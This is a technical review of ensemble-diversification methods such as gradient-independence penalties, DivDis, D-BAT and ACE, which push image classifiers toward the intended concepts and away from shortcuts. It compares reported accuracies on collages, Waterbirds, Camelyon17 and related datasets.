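Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, made the collages by placing four small pictures in a square. Each tile comes from a different dataset and shows one of two classes:

- MNIST: a handwritten 0 or 1
- SVHN: a 0 or 1 photographed on a house
- Fashion-MNIST: a pullover or a coat
- CIFAR-10: a car or a truck

In training, all four tiles match the label. A collage labelled 0 always contains a handwritten 0, a house number 0, a pullover and a car, so it is impossible to tell from the labels which tile matters. In each of the four test sets, a different tile matches the label and the other three are random. A model that relies only on the handwritten digit therefore scores close to 100% on the MNIST test set and about 50% on the others, for an average of 62.5%.

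The 2022 experiments used collages shrunk to 16×16 grey pixels and small, fully connected networks, which have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. For each ensemble and test set, the table gives the accuracy of the model that did best on that set, so the model may differ between sets. The average covers all four sets, including Fashion-MNIST.

| Training | Models | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Average |
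|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 8 | 99.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Penalty on gradient length | 8 | 96.6% | 52.1% | 54.3% | 63.8% |
| Independence, squared cosine | 8 | 99.7% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 63.0% |
| Independence, squared cosine | 1,024 | 99.5% | 58.1% | 63.0% | 71.9% |
| Independence, dot product | 8 | 99.5% | 53.5% | 50.5% | 64.2% |
| Independence, dot product | 128 | 98.7% | 84.9% | 61.5% | 79.2% |
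| Independence and on-manifold, PCA | 8 | 97.3% | 69.8% | 60.0% | 72.3% |
| Independence and on-manifold, VAE | 8 | 96.5% | 85.1% | 62.1% | 76.2% |
| The same, then fine-tuning | 8 | 99.7% | 90.9% | 67.4% | 84.8% |
| Upper bound | | 99.9% | 92.4% | 68.6% | 85.5% |

Teney and colleagues got the upper bound by training on pictures in which only the relevant tile matched the label. This bound is low for CIFAR-10 because cars and trucks are hard to tell apart at this size.

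Ordinary training found only the handwritten digit, the easiest of the four concepts. Eight models trained with the squared-cosine penalty did barely better, averaging 63.0%. With 1,024 models, the average rose to 71.9%. Choosing the best of so many models should inflate the score by only a point or two if the test sets kept their original size of 10,240 pictures. Some of the 1,024 models had therefore found tiles other than the digit.

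The dot-product penalty, from the 2021 study, does not divide by the gradients' lengths, so it also falls when the gradients shrink. With 128 models it averaged 79.2%, well above 1,024 models with the cosine, but with eight it averaged only 64.2%. Shrinking the gradients does not fully explain its success, because a penalty on gradient length alone reached only 63.8%. That result also counts against using smoothness as a substitute for searching for concepts, at least on these pictures.

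### One pixel each

Teney and colleagues plotted the models' input gradients on test pictures to see what the models used. Each model trained only for independence relied on one or a few pixels. Teney and colleagues call these trivial solutions "akin to adversarial examples". An ensemble needed far more than 32 models before any model in it used features outside the MNIST tile.

An example with two pixels shows why models that each read a few pixels satisfy the penalty. Suppose pixels p and q belong to the handwritten digit and are always equal in real collages. One model outputs p and the other outputs q. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular, yet the models give the same output for every real collage. They differ only if someone changes p without changing q, which takes the picture off the manifold.

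Teney and colleagues saw the same behaviour in their 2021 study when they trained models one after another, penalising each new model for resembling earlier ones. Every new model used another pixel of the handwritten digit, and none used a different part of the picture, even after a very large number of models. Training all the models at once worked better, and they dropped the sequential method.

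The comparison with adversarial examples is only an analogy, since nobody attacked these models. A pixel in the middle of a handwritten digit can be nearly black in a 0 and nearly white in a 1. Changing it by a few intensity steps would not reverse that, although a large change would. The disagreement between two such models may therefore not be brittle in the strict sense. The experiment is stronger evidence for a broader problem, that models can meet a diversity objective by each using a different part of the same concept.

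How quickly the models stop relying on the digit also depends on the set-up. In the 2021 version, eight models trained with the dot product already averaged 73.7%, almost ten points more than in 2022. The later version blended neighbouring pixels when shrinking the collages, adjusted the contrast and used smaller networks. Teney and colleagues did not test which of these changes caused the difference.

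### Penalising off-manifold gradients

The 2022 remedy adds a second penalty, the on-manifold loss. It projects each model's gradient onto an approximation of the data manifold and measures how much the projection changes it:

L = ‖proj(∇f) − ∇f‖²

In the two-pixel example, natural pictures vary only along the direction in which p and q change together. The gradient (1, 0) projects onto this direction as (½, ½), so its on-manifold loss is ¼ + ¼ = ½, and (0, 1) has the same loss. If both models average the two pixels, their gradients are both (½, ½), which makes this loss zero but the cosine between the gradients 1. To keep both penalties low, one model has to use something that varies separately from the digit, such as another tile.

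The projection requires a model of the manifold, and Teney and colleagues tried two kinds. The first, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the directions in which a set of pictures varies most. They kept the first 24 directions, which covered about 85% of the variance, and discarded the part of each gradient outside them. PCA can represent only a flat surface, so they also tried a variational autoencoder (VAE), which can represent a curved one. A VAE is a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers, here 24, and rebuilds the picture from them. To project a gradient, they passed it through the VAE's layers as if it were a very small change to the picture.

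The number 24 came from distances between neighbouring pictures, which gave an estimate of 23.8 dimensions. At most 24 gradients can be mutually perpendicular in 24 dimensions, so the method should support at most 24 models. As predicted, ensembles of 4 to 24 models worked well in the experiments, and accuracy fell in larger ones.

With both penalties, models specialised in different tiles. Their gradients covered whole regions of the picture instead of isolated pixels, although nothing in the networks' design favoured regions. Eight models averaged 76.2% with the VAE, which is higher than the result for 1,024 models with the squared cosine alone. The same pattern appeared when the inputs came from a frozen, pretrained network instead of raw pixels.

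A fine-tuning step then removed both penalties. It assigned each pixel to the model with the largest gradient there. In the training pictures for every other model, it replaced that pixel with values from other collages. Each model could then learn its own part of the picture without interference, which raised the average to 84.8%, within one percentage point of the upper bound.

Ross and colleagues had suggested a stricter approach, which projects the gradients onto the manifold and compares only the projections. Teney and colleagues found that it failed in early experiments on the collages because the objective was too hard to optimise.

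The remedy depends on the data used to fit the manifold model. Teney and colleagues fitted theirs to the unlabelled training and test collages together, so it covered all combinations of tiles. In the training collages, the four classes always change together, so a model fitted only to those might well treat a change to one tile as unnatural. The method therefore needs unlabelled pictures in which the concepts don't always occur together, much like methods that compare predictions on target data.

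The penalty also separates natural from unnatural variation, but natural variation can include signals that people cannot see. The faint camera trace in the worked example varies across the target photographs and, spread over 10,000 pixels, has as much total variance as the visible background. PCA would therefore keep it, and the on-manifold loss would let a head use it freely. The collage test sets contain no deliberate signal of this kind, so they cannot show how often it would matter.

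In one respect the collages are an easy test for a gradient penalty, because each concept has its own pixels. An object's colour and shape share the same pixels, so it may be harder to separate them by making models rely on different parts of the image.

### Tissue slides and questions about photographs

Teney and colleagues also tried the method on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue that a model must label as tumour or normal. The training and test images come from different hospitals. Teney and colleagues trained 12 linear classifiers on the features of a frozen pretrained network. The input gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, and the strict projection worked in this setting.

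| Training on Camelyon17 | Best classifier's test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.4% |
| Independence | 74.6% |
| Independence and on-manifold loss, PCA | 79.0% |
| Independence and on-manifold loss, VAE | 80.3% |
| Independence after strict projection, VAE | 76.3% |
| Independence after strict projection, PCA | 81.6% |

Fine-tuning and combining the best classifiers raised the last figure to 82.5%. The independence penalty alone added more than six points, much more than on the collages. Part of this gain comes from selecting the best classifier. Ordinary classifiers trained from different random starts were nearly identical, so selecting the best of them gained nothing. The penalty spread accuracies above and below the baseline, so the best of 12 classifiers can beat the baseline even if the typical one does not.

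These results also come from the first of ten pretrained networks, which gained the most from strict projection with PCA. Across all ten, independence alone improved the best classifier's accuracy by an average of 2.6 points, and strict projection with PCA improved it by 6.0. For one network, independence lowered accuracy by 1.5 points and strict projection improved it by almost nothing.

The main limitation of all these experiments is that the best model is chosen with test labels. Teney and colleagues argue that this shows what a perfect selection method could achieve, and they leave selection to other means. On Camelyon17, a validation set from another hospital was not a reliable substitute, because the classifier that did best on it was typically not the best on the test hospital. A small labelled sample from the test hospital worked much better. Accuracy on fewer than 1,000 of its images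 had a correlation of 0.999 with accuracy on the full test set. An ambiguity detector requires labels of this kind anyway, but a person can pick a useful model only if the detector contains one.

The third test used GQA, a collection of questions about photographs. On yes/no questions with uncommon answers, the best of three ordinary models reached 66.5% accuracy. Training for independence raised this to 67.1%, and adding the on-manifold loss raised it to 72.5%. Neither version improved accuracy on the full set of questions. Teney and colleagues also compared which parts of the photographs the models relied on. The average correlation between models fell from 0.68 to 0.57 with independence alone, and to 0.59 with both penalties. The models trained only for independence were therefore slightly more diverse but gained much less accuracy, so diversity of attention was a poor guide to whether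 the models had found useful features.

The 2021 study also trained 64 models to recognise activities such as climbing in real photographs, then tested them on photographs taken in unfamiliar surroundings. The diversity penalty raised the best model's accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. But two penalties that do not compare models, one discouraging steep gradients and the other large outputs, reached 67.0%. The best model's gain on these photographs may therefore not have come from diversity.

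### Copying a feature into two channels

When heads share a network, the shared part, called a feature extractor, turns the picture into a list of numbers, called channels, that the heads read. Teney and colleagues warn against training a shared extractor with the independence penalty, because the extractor can put copies of one feature in separate channels.

Suppose the extractor writes the background into two channels, h₁ = c and h₂ = c, and the first head reads h₁ while the second reads h₂. Their gradients with respect to the channels are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are independent, but their gradients with respect to the picture are identical, and so are their predictions. This loophole is even easier than the single-pixel solutions because the heads don't have to find different evidence in the picture.

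Teney and colleagues avoid the problem by freezing the extractor so that it cannot make copies to satisfy the penalty, but the heads can then use only the features it has already learned. Measuring the gradients at the pixels would also detect the copies, but it would take more compute. An on-manifold loss on the channels might detect them too, since h₁ and h₂ never vary separately, but its manifold model would need updating as the extractor changes.

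Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization*, applied a gradient penalty inside a single network. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and processes them with several attention heads, which are internal components that combine information from different patches (unlike the output heads discussed so far). The penalty makes the gradients that pass through different attention heads less alike. They hoped the transformer's existing tendencies would steer it away from the adversarial-like solutions.

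They tested it on Waterbirds, which shows land birds and water birds mostly against matching backgrounds. The ordinary transformer reached 83.4% when the backgrounds changed, and the penalty alone raised this only to 83.9%. Keeping just the best attention head, chosen with labelled pictures from the new setting, gave 85.7% without the penalty and 88.0% with it. The penalty therefore helped mainly when someone could choose the right head afterwards. Waterbirds is also easier than the collages because its training set includes 240 birds on the wrong background, so the labels contain some evidence about whether they refer to the bird or the background.

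A similar problem arises when researchers make networks' weights, rather than their gradients, perpendicular. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, points out that two vectors can be perpendicular and still share their largest values. For example, suppose two vectors share one entry of 10 and have 100 further entries that are +1 in one and −1 in the other. Their dot product is zero, although their most important entry is the same. Ensembles trained with such a constraint did no better than ensembles from random restarts.

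### Disagreeing on generated pictures

Comparing predictions on realistic pictures avoids the problem of off-manifold gradients, but it requires pictures that pair the concepts differently from the training data. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues generate such pictures in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023). They use a diffusion model, which learns to make pictures by removing noise step by step. Even when its training pictures always pair a certain colour with a certain shape, the model sometimes produces new pairings.

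Early in training, the generator's output doesn't yet resemble the data, and late in training it reproduces the original pairings, so Scimeca and colleagues stopped in between and generated 3,000 pictures. They then trained 100 networks to fit the real labels and disagree on the generated pictures, using five measures of disagreement. To find out which concept each network relied on, they tested it on real pictures in which the concepts were separate, and assigned it to the concept on which it scored highest.

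Without the disagreement term, all 100 networks used the same shortcut. The table shows the largest share of networks that moved away from it under any of the five measures. The last two columns give average accuracy on held-out pictures of the original kind, first with ordinary training and then with the measure that moved the most networks on generated pictures.

| Dataset and shortcut | Left the shortcut, generated pictures | Left the shortcut, real pictures | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, generated pictures |
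|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes: colour | 11% | 16% | 100% | about 78.5% |
| UTKFace: ethnicity | 23% | 38% | 92.0% | 81.6% |
| CelebA faces: pale skin | 9% | 14% | 85.7% | 65.0% |

On their measures of output diversity, ensembles trained on generated pictures almost always scored within 5% of those trained on real ones, and both were typically over 50% more diverse than ordinary ensembles. Yet at least 77% of the networks still relied on the shortcut. With mutual information, which they adapted from Lee and colleagues, only 6% of networks stopped relying on colour, 2% on ethnicity and none on pale skin. Much of the diversity must therefore have come from something other than networks switching to a different concept.

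Some of the disagreement probably came from mistakes, since accuracy fell. Networks might also learn to disagree only on generated pictures, because generators leave traces that a classifier can detect. This would satisfy the disagreement term without changing how the networks classify real photographs. Scimeca and colleagues did not test for this, or measure whether small perturbations could remove the disagreements.

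An earlier workshop version, *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023), shows the loss of accuracy most clearly. On the UTKFace photographs, one measure of disagreement moved 46% of the networks away from relying on ethnicity, but average accuracy fell from 93.1% to 58.8% (guessing gets 50%). Mutual information, another measure, kept accuracy at 88.6% but moved only 2% of the networks.

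## Heads trained to disagree on unlabelled images: DivDis and D-BAT

Two methods from 2022 make models differ by using real, unlabelled pictures from the new setting, so no pictures need to be generated. DivDis, short for *Diversify and Disambiguate*, was developed by Lee and colleagues and trains heads to give statistically independent answers on these pictures. D-BAT, or Diversity-By-disAgreement Training, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues introduced in *Agree to Disagree*, trains a second model to contradict the first on them.

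### DivDis: independent answers

DivDis uses one network with several heads, usually two. Each training step takes a batch of labelled source pictures and a batch of unlabelled target pictures, and lowers this loss:

Σ J(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ R(fᵢ)

J is a head's loss on the source labels. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target data, summed over pairs of heads, and R is a regulariser. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ were both 10 in many experiments.

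To estimate I, Lee and colleagues average the heads' joint predictions over the target batch. This gives P(a, b), the probability that one head answers a while the other answers b. They compare it with the value it would have if the heads were independent:

I = Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Suppose two confident heads each label half of the target pictures "cow". If they agree on half of the pictures, their mutual information I is 0. If they agree on all or none of them, I is log 2, or about 0.69.

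Lee and colleagues chose mutual information to rule out pairing a head with its "adversary", which uses the same features but always gives the opposite answer. Each head's answer determines the other's, so their mutual information is as high as it can be and the loss penalises the pair.

A head that predicts "cow" for every target picture would also have zero mutual information with any other head. The regulariser discourages this by penalising the difference between each head's average prediction on the target pictures and an expected mix of labels, usually the mix in the source data.

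After training, Lee and colleagues obtain labels for the target pictures on which the heads disagree most, usually 16 of them, and keep the head with the most correct answers. They also prove how many labels are enough if the pictures are chosen at random:

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

The number of labels the procedure needs to pick the best head depends on the gap between the two best heads' error rates. With two heads, picking the better one with at least 95% probability takes 36 labels if the gap is 0.5 and about 3,500 if it is 0.05. Two background heads that differ only in a faint pattern may have nearly equal error rates, so labels would do little to distinguish them, and neither would classify images by the animal anyway.

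### D-BAT: contradicting an earlier model

D-BAT begins with an ordinary model, h₁. It then trains a separate model, h₂, to minimise

J(h₂) + α · A(h₁, h₂)

Here J is again the loss on the source labels and α is a weight. A measures agreement on the unlabelled pictures. For two labels, 0 and 1, it is the average of

−log [p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)]

where p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ gives to label 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the chance that the models would give different labels if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Suppose h₁ is 99% sure that a picture shows a cow. The penalty is 3.9 if h₂ is equally sure of "cow", 0.69 if h₂ is undecided, and 0.02 if h₂ is 99% sure of "camel". With more than two labels, the method takes one model's top answer as one label and groups all the others together.

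Pagliardini and colleagues justify this with a worst-case argument. They assume that some classifier is right on both the source data and the new data. On the new data, h₁ then can't be wrong more often than it disagrees with the model that differs from it most while still fitting the source labels. Training h₂ to be that model therefore estimates how wrong h₁ might be, and h₂ may turn out to be the better classifier. They train the models one after the other because training them together was unstable and tended to lose the simplest solution, which is sometimes the right one.

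They also prove that D-BAT finds the other concept in a simple setting. Let c be the background and s the animal, each coded as 0 or 1. In the source data c = s = y, and h₁ answers c. The unlabelled pictures are the ones in which c and s differ:

| Background c | Animal s | Where it occurs | h₁ | What h₂ must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Source | 0 | 0, to fit the label |
| 1 | 1 | Source | 1 | 1, to fit the label |
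| 1 | 0 | Unlabelled | 1 | 0, to contradict h₁ |
| 0 | 1 | Unlabelled | 0 | 1, to contradict h₁ |

In every row, h₂'s answer equals s, so h₂ has become an animal classifier.

The proof assumes that the unlabelled data contain the features only in new combinations, which Pagliardini and colleagues call counterfactual correlations, and that the images have only two features. It therefore does not show whether h₂ would use a faint third feature if there were one.

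### Evidence that heads find concepts

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on existing datasets after removing every source example that broke the spurious correlation. For Waterbirds, this left only water birds on water and land birds on land. The unlabelled target pictures included all four combinations of bird and background. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination and compares DivDis with Group DRO, which gives more weight to the groups of examples with the highest loss.

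| Label, and the feature that coincides with it | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird; background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Open mouth; lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractiveness; smile | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair; high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy make-up; big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |

DivDis did much better than ordinary training on four of the five tasks and worse on the fifth. The gain on Waterbirds doesn't come from using target labels to choose a head, because choosing between two ordinary models in the same way gave only 36.0%.

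DivDis had a smaller effect on the chest X-rays. For patients without a drain, it raised the score for detecting a collapsed lung from 0.717 to 0.737, where guessing would score 0.5. For patients with a drain, the score stayed almost the same.

Pagliardini and colleagues built three datasets with complete spurious correlations. In Colored-MNIST, each handwritten digit has its own colour in the source data and a random colour in the test data. The "dominoes" join a handwritten 0 or 1 to a picture of clothing or a vehicle, and the test labels depend on that picture. The table also includes three existing datasets, among them Office-Home, which shows 65 kinds of everyday object in several visual styles. Each figure is the test accuracy of whichever of two models did better on labelled validation pictures.

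| Dataset | Ordinary | D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test data | Ordinary | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | 12.3% | 90.2% | 27.1% | 90.1% |
| MNIST/Fashion-MNIST dominoes | 52.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 89.0% |
| MNIST/CIFAR dominoes | 50.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | – | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.3% | 88.8% |

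The second pair of Colored-MNIST figures comes from a version with only five digits, in which guessing gets 20%.

The large gains are good evidence that a model found the second concept. A head that combined the background with a meaningless trace, like 2c + 40u in the worked example, would get about half of the wrong-background birds right, far fewer than the DivDis head did. But we can't tell from these accuracies whether the head uses the visible bird. In the relabelling experiments, faint patterns were enough to recognise many unaltered frogs, and similar patterns might help a head recognise water birds on any background.

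Lee and colleagues also looked at heat maps of the regions that influence each head. On the MNIST/CIFAR dominoes, one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle, as intended. But a heat map shows where the evidence is, and a faint pattern on the vehicle would light up the same region as its shape. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes a similar limit in a method that explains models by dividing images into segments. The method could find a visible tag but would miss blur and other signals that people can't see.

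DivDis also did fairly well on the four-part collages. With four heads, it reached 75.1% on the house numbers, 66.1% on the clothing and 53.4% on the vehicles, compared with 50% for guessing on each. When Lee and colleagues doubled the collages' width and height, DivDis did about as well, but their implementation of the 2021 gradient penalty fell to about 50% on everything except the handwritten digit. The penalty had also failed on the smaller collages when the models shared an extractor, which fits Teney and colleagues' warning that an extractor can copy one feature into several channels.

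### What real pictures rule out

DivDis and D-BAT compare models' predictions on real, unlabelled images, which removes the easiest brittle solutions. Neither method rewards models for using different pixels of the same digit, or for differing in any other direction along which the unlabelled images never vary. The on-manifold penalty needs a separate model of natural images to achieve something similar.

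For a two-dimensional illustration, Pagliardini and colleagues generated the unlabelled data by moving each source point a short distance to wherever the two models disagreed most. This method needs no real images, but they report that it does not work for deep networks with high-dimensional inputs. A tiny perturbation can usually make such networks disagree, so h₂ can disagree without learning a new concept.

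However, real pictures can contain faint patterns of their own, such as traces left by a camera or by a hospital's scanner and stains. The worked example shows how each loss treats them. Its background c and animal s are ±1, and its camera trace u is 0 in the source data and ±0.1 in the target data. Suppose a head computes 2c(1 − 200u²). On source pictures it outputs 2c, as head 1 does. On target pictures 200u² is 2, so it outputs −2c and disagrees with head 1 on every one. It uses only the background and an invisible trace that reveals which dataset a picture belongs to.

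The table compares possible partners for head 1, which computes 2c. All fit the source labels equally well. Lower scores are better.

| Second head | Mutual information (DivDis) | Agreement penalty (D-BAT) |
|---|---|---|
| 2c, a copy | 0.18 | 1.56 |
| 2c + 40u, background and trace | 0.004 | 1.17 |
| 2c(1 − 200u²), dataset detector | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 2s, animal independent of background | 0 | 0.90 |
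| 2s, animal always in conflict with background | 0.18 | 0.24 |

When animal and background are independent in the target data, DivDis's loss is lowest for the animal head, but only by 0.004. D-BAT's loss is much lower for the dataset detector. When the two concepts always conflict, D-BAT's loss is the same for the animal head and the dataset detector, while DivDis's loss is lowest for the head that adds the faint trace. In that case, how hard each head is to learn matters more than the disagreement term.

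The dataset detector's disagreement is also brittle in the strict sense, because reducing u by only about 0.03, from 0.1 to just below 0.071, makes the detector agree with head 1 again.

### When the datasets are easy to tell apart

Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails to produce diverse features when distinguishing the source data from the unlabelled data is easier than learning a new feature. h₂ can then keep using the old feature and change its answers only on images that look like the unlabelled data.

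In the D-BAT experiments, larger networks overfit the unlabelled data more easily and so needed a smaller weight on disagreement, α. The best α ranged from 1 down to one millionth, the value for a ResNet-50 on Camelyon17, whose images come from different hospitals. The paper's second reason for a small α is that strong pressure to disagree makes h₂ give wrong answers when h₁ is already right about the new data. Accuracy on Camelyon17 still rose by almost 13 points, so hospital traces in the images did not prevent D-BAT from helping, but the experiment doesn't identify which features the better model used.

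The results on MNIST/CIFAR dominoes are also consistent with this limitation. D-BAT's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 58.0% when the unlabelled pictures showed frogs, cats and other categories instead of cars and trucks. A model could detect that those pictures were foreign and reverse its digit-based answer on them. Pagliardini and colleagues did not test whether this happened, and the lack of cars and trucks could also have made the relevant feature harder to learn.

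*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) deliberately uses such a difference to detect unusual satellite images. Each training picture has a 30% chance of being blurred, and the heads learn the correct labels for the clear pictures and learn to disagree on the blurred ones. With pictures of cows and camels, this would do little to separate the animal from the background, because a blurred picture of a cow on grass still shows both together. The heads can meet the objective simply by responding to the blur.

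### The unlabelled data and the network both matter

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, studied when the two methods find the intended concept. They began with points in a square. The source data fill two opposite corners, so either the horizontal or the vertical position alone predicts the label. The first model uses the vertical position, but the intended concept is the horizontal position.

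If the unlabelled points lie only in the other two corners, where the two rules conflict, D-BAT learns the correct rule, while a version of DivDis that trains one model at a time learns a diagonal boundary that mixes the two rules. If the unlabelled points fill all four corners evenly, DivDis learns the correct rule, while D-BAT learns the reverse of its first model, which contradicts the source labels. Pagliardini and colleagues used the conflicting case to argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity, but the balanced case favours mutual information.

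On the MNIST/CIFAR dominoes, moving away from a method's best mix of unlabelled data lowered accuracy by up to 30 points, and tuning the weight on disagreement did not recover the loss. The effect was smaller on photographs of faces, where the label was hair colour and the spurious feature was gender. Switching from unlabelled data in which the two features always conflicted to balanced data lowered D-BAT's accuracy from 84.6% to 82.8% and raised that of the one-at-a-time DivDis from 84.8% to 86.1%.

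Daniels and colleagues make the same comparison in terms of correlation and the mix rate. They add that neither method has a principled rule for tuning or for deciding when to stop training. Lee and colleagues are more optimistic. In their tests, settings that gave good accuracy on held-out source data also tended to do well on the target data.

The network's architecture and pretraining also mattered. The table shows some of Benoit and colleagues' results on the completely correlated version of Waterbirds, again for the worst combination of bird and background. The D-BAT figures are for its second model, and the DivDis figures are for its better head.

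| Network and pretraining | Ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels and adversarial training | 20.9% | 49.7% | 47.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet without labels (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet without labels (DINO) | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |

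DivDis scored lower in Benoit and colleagues' experiments than in the original study, perhaps partly because they used a different version of the dataset and turned off random augmentation of the training images. Its success still depended heavily on pretraining. Without pretraining, the disagreement term did not lead DivDis or D-BAT to a good bird classifier.

The best network also depended on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues kept the same source pictures and built two unlabelled sets from CIFAR-10. With one set, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using a ResNet-18. With the other, it reached 55.4% using the fully connected network and 77.0% using the ResNet-18. The two networks learn different shortcuts first, and D-BAT works best when the intended labels in the unlabelled data conflict with the shortcut its first model learned.

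### More disagreement without more concepts

Adding heads might seem to make it more likely that one of them finds the right concept. Benoit and colleagues prove that disagreement alone can't guarantee this, even with almost twice as many heads as target pictures. Take four target pictures that all show cows, and write + for "cow" and − for "camel". Seven heads could answer as follows:

+−+−, ++−−, +−−+, −+−+, −−++, −++−, −−−−

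Any two of these heads agree on at most half of the images, and none is right on more than half. A flexible network can produce any of these patterns while fitting the source labels, so something other than the disagreement term must steer it towards patterns that make sense. In the Waterbirds and Office-Home experiments, going from two heads to five did not meaningfully improve DivDis, and using many more made it worse.

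When Scimeca and colleagues trained 100 networks with their version of the DivDis loss, at least 86% of the networks relied on the shortcut in every dataset, even with real unlabelled pictures. The large number of networks may help explain this. Benoit and colleagues' preliminary tests suggest that training optimises the DivDis loss poorly with more than about eight heads, because the loss averages over all pairs. The results for 100 networks are therefore weak evidence about what two heads would do.

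Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, tried both methods on ImageNet, training only the last two layers of each of five models. On lightly corrupted photographs, the five models gave an average of 1.04 different answers per picture with either method, compared with 1.09 for an ordinary ensemble. At this scale, the methods produced hardly any disagreement on those pictures, whether from brittle features or from others.

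Their own method makes models disagree on hard training images instead of separate unlabelled ones. The version they selected for detecting corrupted images raised the average number of different answers per image to 5.00, the maximum for five models. But the models also averaged 5.00 different answers on ordinary validation images. At most one of five different answers can match an image's official label, so the models' average accuracy on the validation images was at most about 20%. This disagreement therefore cannot come from five concepts that all fit the source data.

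### Heads that are consistent but miss the concept

A head that misses the intended concept might be making nearly random predictions on new images, or it might have learned a regular pattern that people wouldn't choose. Benoit and colleagues tested this by training two new networks, from different random initializations, with each head's predictions as labels, then measuring how often the two networks agreed on unseen images. Random labels produce low agreement because there is no pattern for both networks to learn.

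| Labels, for networks without pretraining | Agreement, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Agreement, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.83 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Random on new pictures | 0.63 | 50% | 0.55 | 50% |
| D-BAT | 0.82 | 60.1% | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| DivDis | 0.81 | 57.3% | 0.91 | 28.9% |

The heads' answers were about as learnable as the intended labels but matched them poorly. Pretraining on ImageNet raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 59.1% for D-BAT and 81.3% for DivDis, while agreement stayed high at 0.86 for both methods.

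This is the clearest evidence that the two methods can learn regular patterns other than the intended concept, though it does not show that the patterns are invisible. The Waterbirds heads may have used the background, and the CIFAR-10 heads may have used colour, which the spurious labels in that experiment roughly followed. Invisible patterns could also produce high agreement, since separately trained networks share many non-robust features. A flaw peculiar to one network is less likely, because new networks would have trouble learning it.

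### No direct test for non-robust features

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether heads trained with DivDis or D-BAT rely on non-robust features. The experiments above measure accuracy, agreement or the region of an image a head uses, but none perturbs the images to test whether the heads still disagree.

The closest evidence comes from Benoit and colleagues' comparison. Starting from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 instead of an ordinarily pretrained one lowered worst-group accuracy from 67.7% to 49.7% for D-BAT and from 70.5% to 47.1% for DivDis. If non-robust features were the main obstacle, a network that relies on them less might be expected to raise accuracy.

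This is only weak evidence against the worry. The adversarial training limited perturbations to an L2 norm of 0.05. Spread evenly over a standard ImageNet picture, that changes each pixel value by about a thirtieth of an 8-bit step, so the network may have kept most of its non-robust features. Neither method uses adversarial examples in later training, so the heads could also have lost some robustness then. Ordinary training did worse from this starting point too, which suggests that the network's features were less suited to recognising birds.

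The smallest-perturbation test could answer the question more directly if researchers applied it to two DivDis heads trained on the completely correlated version of Waterbirds, using pictures of water birds on land. Running it with and without pretraining would show whether the heads that miss the bird also disagree in a more brittle way.

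## Asking for less disagreement: ACE

DivDis works best when two concepts give different answers on about half the target pictures, and D-BAT works best when they differ on all of them. Benoit and colleagues suggested mixing the two losses according to an estimate of the mix rate, or collecting unlabelled pictures with a suitable mix rate. ACE, a 2025 algorithm by Daniels and colleagues, instead takes a lower bound on the mix rate from the user. It trains the heads to disagree on only that share of the target pictures, choosing the ones where the heads are already closest to disagreeing.

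### How ACE chooses pictures

With two heads, the loss is

J(f₁) + J(f₂) + λ · [A(cow, camel) + A(camel, cow)]

J is a head's loss on the source labels and λ is a weight. A(cow, camel) rewards one kind of disagreement, in which head 1 answers "cow" and head 2 answers "camel". For each target picture, the cost of that pair of answers is

−log p₁(cow) − log p₂(camel)

and A averages this cost over the k pictures where it is lowest. If the batch has N pictures and the bound r is split evenly between the two kinds of disagreement, k is N·r/2.

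Suppose there are 100 target pictures and the bound is 0.1, so k = 5. Suppose also that both heads mostly use the background, but head 2 has begun to respond to the animal.

| Picture | Number | Head 1, "cow" | Head 2, "cow" | Cost of (cow, camel) | Cost of (camel, cow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 45 | 98% | 98% | 3.93 | 3.93 |
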